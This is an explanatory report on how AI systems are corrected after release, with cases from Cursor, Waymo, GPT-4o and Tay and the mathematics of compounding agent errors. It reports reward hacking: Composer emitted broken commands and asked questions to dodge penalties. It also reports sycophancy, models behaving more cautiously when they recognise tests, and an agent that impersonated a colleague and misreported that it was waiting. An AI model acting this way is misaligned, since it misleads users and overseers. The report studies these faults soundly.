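Making a suggestion is therefore better than making none only if the user has more than a 25% chance of accepting it. A suggestion with a 40% chance of being accepted has an average reward of 0.15, and one with a 10% chance has an average reward of -0.15. Training on this reward teaches the model when to suggest nothing, without a separate filter.

The method needs feedback on the current version's own suggestions, so Cursor has to release each update before it can collect data for the next. In September 2025, releasing an update and collecting the data took 1.5 to 2 hours. At 400 million requests a day, the system handles 25 to 33 million requests in that time.

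Cursor reported that the resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions and had a 28% higher acceptance rate. Together, these figures mean that users accepted about as many suggestions as before, so the gain was nearly all in fewer interruptions. If users had accepted 30 out of every 100 suggestions before, they would now accept about 30 out of 79, and the number they rejected would fall from 70 to 49.

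By March 2026 Cursor was using a similar loop for Composer, which edits code and runs commands. A live comparison of Composer 1.5 found that 2.28% more of its edits stayed in users' code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies, and response times fell by 10.3%. But Jackson and colleagues describe two faults that training on user feedback introduced.

One error arose because Cursor discarded Composer's incorrectly written commands from the training data, so they never counted against the model. Composer started to produce broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail, because doing so avoided the penalty for failure. Cursor fixed this by counting broken commands as bad outcomes.

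The other fault was less obvious. Part of the reward depended on the edits Composer made, so Composer could avoid a penalty for a risky edit by asking the user a question instead. Clarifying questions are often the right response, so a reviewer looking at any one of them might see nothing wrong. But the share of responses containing edits kept falling. Cursor noticed the trend through monitoring and changed the reward.

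Jackson and colleagues argue that such behaviour is harder to get away with in real use than in simulation, because real users want their work done and react when it isn't. They say this holds only if the reward captures what users want, and in both cases it didn't. Engineers had to find the mismatch and change how they calculated the reward, since more training on the old reward would have made the problem worse.

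### Waymo's school bus recall

Waymo has had to correct a dangerous fault in its driverless taxis. In autumn 2025, the cars repeatedly stopped or slowed for school buses and then drove past them. Drivers in the United States must generally stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road.

Waymo gave its own account of the error in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety. Waymo's software already had features to keep its cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. Combined with the existing features, this change meant the software could treat a Waymo car that was correctly waiting for a school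 bus as an obstruction and make it drive on.

Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, after a limited release in which it did not find the fault. Its field monitoring recorded the first known case on 22 September. In October, engineers investigated a rise in such events and found the cause. On 30 October, Waymo decided to send out a repair ahead of its normal schedule. It tested the repair and installed it in stages on all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The repair reached the first cars 44 days after the first known case and the last cars after 56 days. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations and no collisions to the fault in that time.

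The school district in Austin, Texas, also monitored Waymo's cars. Its buses have cameras, and it reported violations to the police. Republic World's *US Safety Board Opens Probe Into Waymo Robotaxis Passing Stopped School Buses* (2026) quotes a letter in which a lawyer for the district described a car driving past a bus while a student was still in the road.

The same letter, dated 20 November, reported five incidents that month after the updates. Some of the cars involved may not yet have had the fix, because the rollout lasted until 17 November. The rollout can't explain a further violation, which the district recorded after Waymo told it on 17 November that the problem was fixed. According to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025), the district asked Waymo to stop operating while students were travelling to and from school,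 and Waymo refused. The company said the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations.

On 2 December, Waymo decided to issue a recall, which in this case formally recorded an update that every affected car already had. The violations continued, and by late January 2026 the Austin district had documented 23 (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*).

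At least one of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. On 12 January, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and prompted a remote assistant to say whether the bus's signals were active. The assistant wrongly answered no, and the car drove on. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports these preliminary findings from federal investigators. A software repair that removed the August fault would not have prevented this violation, because the remote assistant made the error.

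In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry covering 2,895 vehicles into whether the repair was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the repair. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026, though that period includes the summer holidays.

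The first repair did not stop Waymo's cars from illegally passing school buses. It may have removed the fault that engineers had found, and NHTSA has not yet determined what caused the later incidents. On 17 November, Waymo could not have known from its road record whether the repair had worked. It received 12 citations over about 50 days, or roughly one every four days. At that rate, even if the repair had done nothing, there would be about a 19% chance of no citations in the next week and about a 3% chance of none in the next two weeks.

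Waymo's cars might illegally pass fewer school buses than human drivers do, but they could have waited each time, so each violation was still an error in this report's sense. None of the violations injured anyone, but if one had killed a child, a later software update could not have undone the death.

### Agreeing future changes in advance

Regulators of medical software face a conflict between checking each version and letting makers correct faults quickly. In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally get new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. A maker that retrains its model often could have to apply repeatedly, while patients continue to get the older version during each review.

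A predetermined change control plan lets a device's maker ask once for permission to make a set of planned changes. Congress gave these plans a legal basis in December 2022. The FDA's current guidance for AI-enabled devices, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, testing and releasing them, and their likely effects. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device.

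Suppose a company sells software that looks for skin cancer in photographs, and it expects to retrain the model for new types of camera. Its plan would specify that change, how the company will collect and label the new photographs, and the minimum accuracy that a retrained model must reach, including for different groups of patients. It would also weigh the benefits of the change against risks such as lower accuracy on the old cameras. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can use it to release a retrained model without another application, but only if the model passes every test in the plan.

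The FDA's December 2024 edition of the guidance covers models that software updates automatically as well as those that people retrain. Test data should be independent of the training data and should generally come from several sites. Makers should tell users on the device's label that updates may change how it performs. If a maker departs from its plan, the device would generally count as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA may go to court to seize it or stop its sale. The guidance is not binding, but it describes how the FDA applies binding laws.

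A series of small changes could also add up to a device very different from the original. The law partly guards against this for new devices that qualify by being substantially equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version of the older one that the FDA authorised before any changes under the plan.

Fixing the pass mark in advance also prevents a company from lowering it later to let a promising new model through. But the plan covers only changes that the maker foresaw. A fault like Waymo's, which came from an unexpected interaction between two parts of the software, may need a repair that isn't in any plan. If that repair is significant, the maker would probably need to submit a new application, so the plan makes routine improvements faster but may not speed up the response to an unexpected fault.

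The 2025 guidance applies only to AI-enabled devices. FDA's *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* lists a general version for medical devices among the documents the agency intended to finalise. An international forum of regulators has also issued guidance on change plans for software. Medmarc's *IMDRF Posts Guidance for Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2026) describes this guidance as an effort to bring national rules closer together.

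Generative models, which produce text or other open-ended outputs, are harder to fit into such plans because a maker can't list everything they might produce. In August, the FDA (2026) published a discussion paper asking for comments on how to assess these models before release and monitor them afterwards. According to Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (2026), the agency is considering whether to accept more uncertainty about a device's benefits and risks before release and rely more on monitoring afterwards. In the discussion paper, the FDA also acknowledges that some users may not recognise a wrong output and may act on it.

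## When does correction fail even though each mistake is cheap?

A model can stay wrong or get worse even if its developer loses almost nothing on each mistake and retrains it constantly. This can happen just because some mistakes never produce feedback.

### The applicants a lender refuses

Retraining may never correct a lending model that refuses too many people, because the lender doesn't find out whether the people it refused would have repaid. Suppose one taxi driver in five defaults on a loan, the same as other borrowers, but by bad luck eight of a lender's first 20 taxi drivers do. The lender retrains its model, which starts to refuse taxi drivers, so the lender gets no new data about them and never learns that the model is wrong. If none of the 20 had defaulted, the model would have underestimated the risk, but the lender would have kept lending to taxi drivers, soon seen some of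 them default, and corrected the model by retraining it.

A lender sees whether a borrower repays or defaults only if it makes the loan. *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) calls this the problem of selective labels. Similarly, police discover crimes only where they patrol, so a model trained on those crimes can keep sending them back to the same areas. Analysts can correct for this by giving more weight to crimes in places that police rarely visit, but that doesn't help with places they never visit.

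Retraining can also strengthen a mistake. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, give an example with two types of loan applicant, all of whom would repay. The lender's simple model can raise one type's score only by lowering the other's. It starts by accepting only the type that makes up 10% of applicants. Those applicants all repay, so retraining makes the model as confident in its rule as its settings allow. If the lender could train the model on all applicants, it would give both types the same score.

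A lender that tests its model only on past borrowers will also overestimate how well the model works. In a simulation in *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024), such a test suggested that about 1.4% of the people the model picked would default. On a representative sample of applicants, about 21% of those it picked defaulted.

The most direct remedy is to approve some refused applicants at random. Karlan and Zinman (2007), in *Expanding Credit Access*, worked with a South African lender whose software randomly selected applicants for approval from those its loan officers had narrowly rejected. The officers followed the software's selection only 53% of the time. Borrowers fully repaid 71.5% of the 172 resulting loans, compared with 76.4% of loans that officers had approved normally. The extra loans seem to have made money, though less than the normal ones. Six to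 twelve months later, applicants selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to be in work than those who weren't, though they reported worse mental health. So refusing these applicants lost the lender little money, but it may have left some of them without a job.

Random approval is more expensive when the lender includes people it would have firmly rejected. *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) describes 1,967 loans that a German company made without scoring the applicants. Their default rate was 1.7 times the rate among applicants the company had accepted normally. Suppose a lender makes 500 such loans of $400 each at 20% interest, and 30% of the borrowers repay nothing. It loses $60,000 on the defaults and earns $28,000 on the rest, so it spends a net $32,000 to learn the default rate to within about four percentage points.

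Statistical remedies cost less but achieve less. Kozodoi and colleagues estimated the outcomes of some refused applications and added them to the training data. On real loans, this cut the default rate among applicants the model selected from 23.9% to 22.1%. Treating every refused applicant as a defaulter raised the rate to 31.4%. Improving the tests of the model helped more, and the researchers estimate that using these tests to decide how many people to accept would raise profits by about 8%. Valdrighi and colleagues instead train the model against the worst case within a plausible range of repayment rates for refused applicants. This provably limits how much the model can differ from one trained on full data, but the guarantee is weak if the range is wide.

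*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) notes that trying out a policy to learn from it may be infeasible when the consequences are serious. For example, a court can't test its judgments by releasing a random sample of the defendants it considers most dangerous.

### Predictions that change the outcome

A model can get feedback on every decision and still fail to correct its mistakes if its predictions affect the outcomes. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a bank that predicts a high risk of default and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. When the customer defaults, the data used for retraining supports the prediction, even if the customer would have repaid at a lower rate.

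Retraining in such cases may settle down or may swing back and forth forever. Suppose a navigation app predicts the travel time on a road. If it predicts 40 minutes, the journey takes 40 minutes. If it predicts less, more drivers choose the road and slow it down, and if it predicts more, drivers avoid the road and it speeds up:

actual time = 40 − ε × (predicted time − 40)

The number ε (epsilon) measures how strongly drivers react. Each night the app retrains on that day's journeys, so it predicts the time it just observed. The last column of the table shows what happens if it instead predicts the average of all times observed so far.

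| Day | Prediction, ε = 0.5 | Prediction, ε = 1.2 | Prediction, ε = 1.2, using all past days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 45 | 52 | 52 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 25.6 | 38.8 |
| 4 | 41.3 | 57.3 | 39.7 |
| 5 | 39.4 | 19.3 | 39.9 |

When the reaction is weak, each error is half the size of the one before, and the prediction approaches 40. But a strong reaction makes each correction overshoot by more than the last, so retraining makes the app worse.

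Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges if

ε < γ/β.

In general, ε is the most the data can shift per unit of change in the model. γ (gamma) measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around the best model, and β (beta) measures how quickly the gradient changes when the data or the model change. For the app, with squared error as the loss, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is ε < 1. The theorem also requires the loss to be smooth and strongly convex, a stricter form of the bowl shape that online gradient descent needs. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) stresses that there is no guarantee if any of these assumptions fails, and neural networks don't satisfy them.

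The condition isn't always necessary in practice. Perdomo and colleagues simulated a lender whose applicants changed details such as their number of open credit lines to get a better score. None of the settings met the theoretical condition for retraining by small gradient steps, but a model retrained that way still converged when applicants reacted weakly, though not when they reacted strongly.

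*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) offers a remedy that doesn't depend on how people react. The developer retrains on the whole history of data, as in the table's last column, and then picks at random among the versions this produces. But old data make the model slower to adapt when the world really does change. If roadworks begin after 100 days, half of the app's data will still describe the old road on day 200.

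A stable model isn't necessarily good, as the bank example shows, and neither is the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues describe a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the forecast. With suitable numbers, a forecast of 75% is stable because heads then comes up 75% of the time. But a forecast of 83% makes the outcome more predictable, so it has a lower average squared error even though heads then comes up only 77% of the time. A developer who chose models only by their accuracy would pick the one that influences people more.

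### Flattery in GPT-4o

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 had plenty of feedback, but some of it rewarded the wrong thing. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes had combined to cause this, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping flattery in check.

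Suppose, hypothetically, that an honest answer scores 8 on the main reward and 6 on user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. Training favours the honest answer until user ratings make up more than 40% of the total, when it starts to favour the flattering one. A developer could therefore raise the weight on user ratings several times without obvious harm before one more small increase changed the model's behaviour.

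OpenAI's tests before release didn't measure flattery. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the positive results and released it. A larger trial with the same measures might only have made the company more confident, because the users' approval was part of the problem.

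The rollout started on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. OpenAI monitored early use and user feedback over the next two days, and by Sunday it was clear something was wrong. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports that the company admitted overemphasizing short-term feedback. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the standing instructions the model receives in every conversation) to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a rollback, which took about 24 hours. Some users therefore had the faulty version for about five days.

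OpenAI said it would add tests for flattery, give more weight to expert testers, let volunteers try some updates early, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release. The rollback removed the update, and the new tests should make the same fault easier to catch. They are less likely to catch a different fault that users also enjoy, and OpenAI acknowledges that its evaluations won't catch everything.

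### One fault in every copy

OpenAI said in its first statement on the episode, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. A fault that wasted one minute of each person's time would waste about 950 years in total.

Suppose that 10,000 human advisers each have a 1% chance of falling into the habit of flattering clients. If they do so independently, about 100 will, and almost certainly no more than 150. If one model with the same 1% chance of having the fault replaces them all, there is a 99% chance that it flatters no clients and a 1% chance that it flatters all of them. The average number of flattered clients is the same, but the model's errors are correlated, meaning they tend to occur together. A company could easily cope with 100 bad advisers but might not survive having 10,000.

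Releasing an update therefore has much higher stakes than any single answer the model gives. Staged release limits how many people a fault reaches, but it didn't protect ChatGPT's users because the trial measured the wrong thing. A developer could also keep several different models in service, or have a second model check the first. But models trained on similar data may share faults, and each extra model costs money to run and maintain.

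### Users who give bad feedback on purpose

Microsoft released the experimental chatbot Tay on Twitter in March 2016. Within hours it was repeating users' racial and political provocations and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse the system. The company's head of research apologised for the offensive posts two days after the launch (Vanian, 2016, *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot*).

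The mistake bounds in online learning theory allow an opponent to choose the inputs, but they assume the feedback reflects what the developer wants. If hostile users control the feedback, a learner can follow the theory perfectly and still learn to do what those users want.

Developers can limit how much any one account contributes. Suppose 1,000 hostile accounts send 100 messages each while 90,000 ordinary users send one each. The hostile accounts supply 53% of the data, but if the developer uses only one message per account, their share falls to about 1%. Attackers can respond by opening more accounts, and the limit also discards most of what honest heavy users contribute. Developers can also run fixed tests before each update as a defence, though this slows learning.

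### Repairs that damage other abilities

Even accurate feedback can lead to a harmful update, because a neural network uses the same weights for many tasks. Suppose an update raises a model's accuracy on 10,000 questions from 70% to 75%. The model might have gained 500 correct answers and lost none, or gained 1,200 and lost 700. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) points out that any change in accuracy equals the share of questions newly answered correctly minus the share newly answered wrongly. A user who relied on one of the 700 lost answers gets no benefit from the higher average.

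Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) measured such losses question by question in *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*. They compared language models' answers on 12 public benchmarks before and after further training, covering almost 30 combinations of model and training method. They also corrected for guessing, since a model that only guesses among four options will seem to forget 19% of the answers between two tests. Forgetting was mostly low to moderate, and larger models generally forgot less. Training models to follow instructions caused larger losses on questions about culture and general knowledge.

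Adding facts one at a time may do more damage. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), a model's average benchmark accuracy fell from 81.0% to 62.3% after researchers trained it on twenty facts in succession. With a different method, which repeated each fact as a plain statement, the model often answered questions about an early fact with material from a later one. The early facts were not completely lost, since the model still assigned them a much higher probability than it had before training on them. These results suggest that developers should retrain on a broad mixture of data instead of patching errors one by one, but the two studies differ in too many ways to settle the question.

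The usual remedy is rehearsal, which mixes old examples, or imitations of them, with the new ones. Harmon and colleagues cite earlier work in which this reduced forgetting, though it protects abilities less well if the old examples don't cover them. They also tested model merging, which combines the weights of different versions, but it did not reliably help.

### Tests that go out of date

A model can also lose its safety training. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that learning from use changes the same weights that make a model refuse harmful requests. In another of its scenarios, a coding assistant gets better at exploiting security flaws by learning from legitimate conversations with security researchers. Tests run before release would not reveal either change.

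Small changes can add up before anyone notices them. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests at first, and each daily update lowers this by 0.1 percentage points. On a test with 1,000 requests, two versions would typically differ by about 0.4 points by chance alone, so comparing each version with the previous day's would probably not reveal the decline. After 100 days, the model would refuse only 89%. Comparing each version with the original would probably reveal the decline within a few weeks.

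If a model is tested repeatedly and also learns from the tests, it may learn to recognise them and behave more cautiously than it does with ordinary users. Developers can partly avoid this by keeping test conversations out of the training data, but the model could still learn to be cautious from similar conversations with users.

The initiative suggests limiting how far a model may drift from its tested state before a new evaluation, logging what it learns, and separating the parts that learn from those responsible for safety. It also suggests checking whether the internal mechanisms behind refusals remain intact after each update, which could reveal damage before the model's behaviour changes. The initiative considers none of these proposals fully developed, and current methods for studying a model's internal mechanisms rely on the model staying fixed.

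### Harm in steps too small to judge

Christiano warns that when nobody can tell how good each decision was, a situation can deteriorate badly even if no single decision matters much. He imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps over thousands of days. AI systems could still cause great harm there if people couldn't understand what each step was doing.

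Suppose an AI system negotiates a company's contracts with its suppliers. Each contract saves a little money but makes the company slightly more dependent on one supplier. A lawyer who reviews any one of them sees a small discount and approves it. If each contract reduces the company's long-run value by 0.1%, a thousand of them reduce it by 63%. Retraining wouldn't help, because the lawyer's approvals would teach the system to negotiate more contracts of the same kind.

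Developers can watch for trends that are invisible in individual decisions, as Cursor did when it noticed that fewer of Composer's responses contained edits. But this works only if someone measures the right quantity and can tell that the change is bad. In the contract example, the company would have to track its dependence on the supplier, which is harder to measure than the discounts. Debate between AI systems might help people judge decisions they can't evaluate alone, but nobody has shown that it works well enough to rule out this kind of gradual harm.

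## How do small error rates add up over a long output?

Language models are autoregressive, meaning they write an answer one token at a time and each token depends on the ones before it. An AI agent, a language model that can use tools such as a web browser or a code editor, also works in steps, and its next action depends on the results of earlier ones. Retraining and rollback help only between outputs. If a coding agent misreads a file at step 20, developers won't retrain it before step 21, so unless the agent detects the mistake itself, it will build the rest of the program on it.

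### When every step has to be right

The simplest model of a long task assumes that every step has the same error rate ε, that errors are independent of one another, and that a single error ruins the whole output. The chance that n steps all succeed is then

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With an error rate of 1% per step, a model completes 10 steps without an error about 90% of the time. Its chance of success falls below one half at 69 steps and is below 1% by 500.

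Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn the formula round to get the horizon, the number of steps that a model can complete with a chosen chance of success s:

n = ln(s) / ln(1 − ε).

The table gives the longest task that meets each target.

| Error rate per step | 50% chance of success | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6 steps | 1 step | none |
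| 1% | 68 steps | 10 steps | 1 step |
| 0.1% | 692 steps | 105 steps | 10 steps |
| 0.01% | 6,931 steps | 1,053 steps | 100 steps |

Halving a low error rate roughly doubles a model's 50% horizon, the number of steps it can take before its chance of having made no errors falls below 50%. A test of single steps might barely detect an improvement from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step, but that improvement lengthens the horizon from 68 steps to 138. Sinha and colleagues point out that horizons could therefore keep doubling at regular intervals even if each gain in accuracy were smaller than the last.

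By the same formula, a user who needs a 99% chance of success can trust a model with a 1% error rate for only one step. To get that reliability over 68 steps, the per-step error rate would have to fall to about 0.015%.

### LeCun's argument against autoregressive models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, argued in 2023 that autoregressive language models are doomed because small error rates compound over a long output. If each token has a 1% chance of taking an answer off course, a 100-token answer stays on course 37% of the time, and a 1,000-token answer about once in 23,000 attempts.

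Models now write coherent answers far longer than that. The formula can still hold, because the error rate could be much lower than 1%. With one error in 15,000 tokens, a model would have about an even chance of writing 10,000 tokens without a mistake.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that the formula treats all tokens alike. In the sentence "The capital of Australia is Canberra, a city in the south-east of the country", a model could easily get "Canberra" wrong, but it would hardly go wrong on "of the country". They divide an answer into k key tokens with error rate a, and n − k other tokens with a much lower error rate b:

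chance of a correct answer ≈ (1 − a)ᵏ × (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

In some research, about 9% of the tokens in ordinary text depended strongly on distant context. If 90 tokens in a 1,000-token answer each have a 1% error rate and the rest are always right, the whole answer is right about 40% of the time.

How quickly success declines with length then depends on how k grows. If key tokens make up 9% of the answer at every length, success still declines exponentially, only about eleven times more slowly, and a 10,000-token answer would be right about once in 8,500 attempts. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that k grows more slowly than the answer and may eventually stop growing, since even a book-length argument rests on a limited number of decisions. In that case reliability would level off. But the 9% figure is a share of tokens and doesn't show how the number of key tokens changes with length. They also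 acknowledge that nobody has measured k and the two error rates together on a single benchmark.

A second objection is that LeCun's calculation treats every error as final, although models can revise what they have written. For example, a model solving an equation may write "that can't be right" and go back to an earlier line.

### Models that repeat their own mistakes

Sinha and colleagues tested whether the error rate stays constant, using a task that needs no planning. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. On every turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total.

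All but the two smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn. Yet by turn 15, fewer than half of the runs by the best model, Qwen3-32B, were still free of errors. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce that result, far above the first-turn rate, so the models were getting worse as they went along.

Accuracy may have fallen because the conversation grew longer or because it contained mistakes. To separate the two causes, the researchers edited the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy on turn 100. When all the earlier answers were right, accuracy was still lower than on turn 1, although models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. When some were wrong, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. The researchers call this effect of earlier mistakes self-conditioning.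 It fits with how language models learn, because a text that already contains many wrong sums is likely to contain more.

Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering did not have this problem. Their accuracy on turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning may have taught these models to aim for a correct result instead of a likely continuation. The record also left out the models' earlier reasoning, which may have helped them approach each turn afresh. In models that don't reason first, removing earlier turns from the record reduced the problem, but asking the models to check their answers did not fully solve it.

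The researchers also measured how many words a model could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432, while DeepSeek-V3, answering without reasoning, managed no more than six. By the horizon formula, 80% accuracy over 2,176 steps corresponds to an error rate of about one in 9,750 steps. A model could in principle add up different parts of the list separately, so the result may not carry over to tasks in which each step depends on the one before.

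### Do short tasks predict long ones?

If the simple model held, developers could predict how often an agent would complete long tasks from its success rate on short ones. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, tested this on 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing. They sorted the tasks by how long a person would need: short (up to 5 minutes), medium (5 to 30 minutes), long (30 minutes to 2 hours) and very long (over 2 hours). Ten open-weight models attempted each task three times with each of two sets of tools, for a total of 23,392 episodes. With the standard tools, average success was 76% on short tasks, 60% on medium ones, 51% on long ones and 52% on very long ones.

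The researchers conclude that success declines faster than the simple model predicts as tasks get longer. They treat a medium task as two short tasks in a row and a long task as four, so they predict the medium-task success rate by squaring the short-task rate, and the long-task rate by raising it to the fourth power. Their two examples are Qwen3 30B on long tasks and Mistral Nemo on medium ones. The table adds three other language models, with the predictions in brackets.

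| Model | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 96% (88%) | 79% (78%) |
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 90% (90%) | 79% (81%) |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 48% (57%) | 22% (33%) |
| Mistral 24B | 74% | 53% (54%) | 63% (30%) |
| Mistral Nemo | 54% | 12% (29%) | 12% (8%) |

Of the ten models, six did worse than predicted on medium tasks, one only slightly, but eight did better than predicted on long tasks. The predictions for long tasks were also too high, because they assumed that a long task takes a person four times as long as a short one, when it takes at least six times as long. The data therefore don't support a general claim that success declines faster than the formula predicts.

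Khanal and colleagues attribute the faster declines to agents' tendency to persist in their errors. That can't be the whole explanation, because the simple model already counts a run as failed at its first error, so later errors don't change the result. Success would decline faster than predicted if the first error became more likely as a run went on, or if long tasks were harder from the start. The study has some evidence that long tasks were harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air failed to complete even the first part in 1% of its runs on short tasks and 25% of its runs on very long tasks.

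How long a task takes a person is also a poor guide to how many steps an agent needs. Some document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes need only four to eight tool calls, while software tasks of the same length need 15 to 25. On a 0-to-1 scale that gives partial credit, the average score in software engineering fell from 0.90 on short tasks to 0.44 on very long ones, while in document processing it fell only from 0.74 to 0.71.

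In tests that count steps directly, accuracy can decline much more slowly than the formula predicts. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models written arithmetic procedures to follow. Average accuracy was 63% on procedures with 5 steps and 20% on those with 95. If the error rate per step had been constant, accuracy at 95 steps would have been about 0.02%.

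Averaging may explain much of that gap. If a fifth of the attempts came from models that almost never made errors and the rest from models that often did, the average success rate would level off near 20%. Many of the procedures also produce some intermediate results that never affect the final answer, so errors in those results do no harm. The models did not succeed by correcting themselves, since they almost never gave a right answer after a wrong one. In many of their failures, they stopped early or gave no answer.

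The same pattern appears in a single recent model. *Grid-Bench* (2026) tests whether a model can work out the state of a small simulated world after a series of events. GPT-5.6 Sol got the whole state right 95% of the time after one event and 13% of the time after 64, where the formula predicts 4%. But *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition* (2026) reports that agents went abruptly from reliable success to collapse as they had to track more interdependent facts. A developer who extrapolated from results below such a threshold would overestimate how well the agent performs above it.

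### Recovering from an error

Agents sometimes recover from mistakes. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) used language models as judges to mark the mistakes in agents' runs. In 69.5% of the runs that contained a mistake, the agent never recovered to solve the task. It did in the other 30.5%, but the formula for n perfect steps would count those runs as failures too.

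*Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with recovery, in which a run is clean, contaminated or failed. A clean run becomes contaminated with probability q at each step. A contaminated run, which contains an error that hasn't yet done lasting damage, returns to clean with probability r or fails permanently with probability b. The table shows how many runs have not failed after 100 steps if b is 5%. The rows where q is 3% and r is 0% or 25% come from the paper, and the others follow from the same equations.

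| Error rate per step (q) | Recovery rate per step (r) | Runs that have not failed after 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0% | 11% |
| 1.5% | 0% | 31% |
| 3% | 25% | 64% |
| 1.5% | 25% | 79% |
| 3% | 50% | 77% |

With a recovery rate of 25%, a contaminated run is five times as likely to recover as to fail, so only one error in six is fatal. Raising the recovery rate from zero to 25% helps far more than halving the error rate. Wang and colleagues conclude that long-run survival in their model depends mainly on the recovery rate. Once agents recover often, though, halving the error rate helps about as much as doubling the recovery rate. These numbers illustrate the mechanism and are not measurements of real agents.

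The same paper examines 95 real failed runs from six systems in which several agents work together. Claude, Anthropic's language model, read each run and recorded where the error entered and what happened to it. Half of the errors had entered by the time the run was 18% complete. In 68 of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 34 runs, the agents changed their plan, tried again or responded in some other way, but they never fully removed the error. Typically an agent changed its next action but kept the false belief behind it.

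The paper describes one such failure at a simulated software company. An agent had to ask a colleague named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to someone else, and then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

These failures suggest that agents often have the information they need to recover but don't use it. However, Wang and colleagues looked only at failed runs, which excludes every run in which an agent recovered fully, so their sample can't be used to estimate a recovery rate. People have also not yet checked Claude's annotations.

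Recovery probably depends on the kind of error. If an agent writes a command with a missing bracket, the computer rejects it and the agent can try again, but if the agent writes a valid command that deletes the wrong file, nothing signals the mistake. *Invocation-Level Reliability of Tool-Using Agents* (2026) therefore gives these two kinds of error separate recovery rates.

Errors can also make the next step harder. Wang and colleagues cite a coding agent based on GPT-4 whose edits eventually succeeded 90.5% of the time, but only 57.2% after a failed edit. Part of that difference may be because difficult edits are more likely to fail both times.

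A developer can also have the system check each step before starting the next and retry those that fail. The formula then applies to the errors that pass the check. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which the check rejects half of all attempts, the model may try each step up to 12 times, and at most one accepted result in 5,000 is wrong. The chance of completing 100 steps correctly is then at least 95.6%. More retries make the model less likely to run out of attempts, but they don't make an accepted result more reliable.

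### Half-lives and time horizons

Most real tasks don't divide neatly into equal steps. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed measuring their length by the time a person would need. He used an idea from survival analysis, the hazard, which is the probability of failing at the next step given no failure so far. If an agent's hazard per minute of human time is constant, its success rate declines exponentially, just as a radioactive substance decays. The agent then has a half-life h, and its chance of completing a task of length t is

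2^(−t/h).

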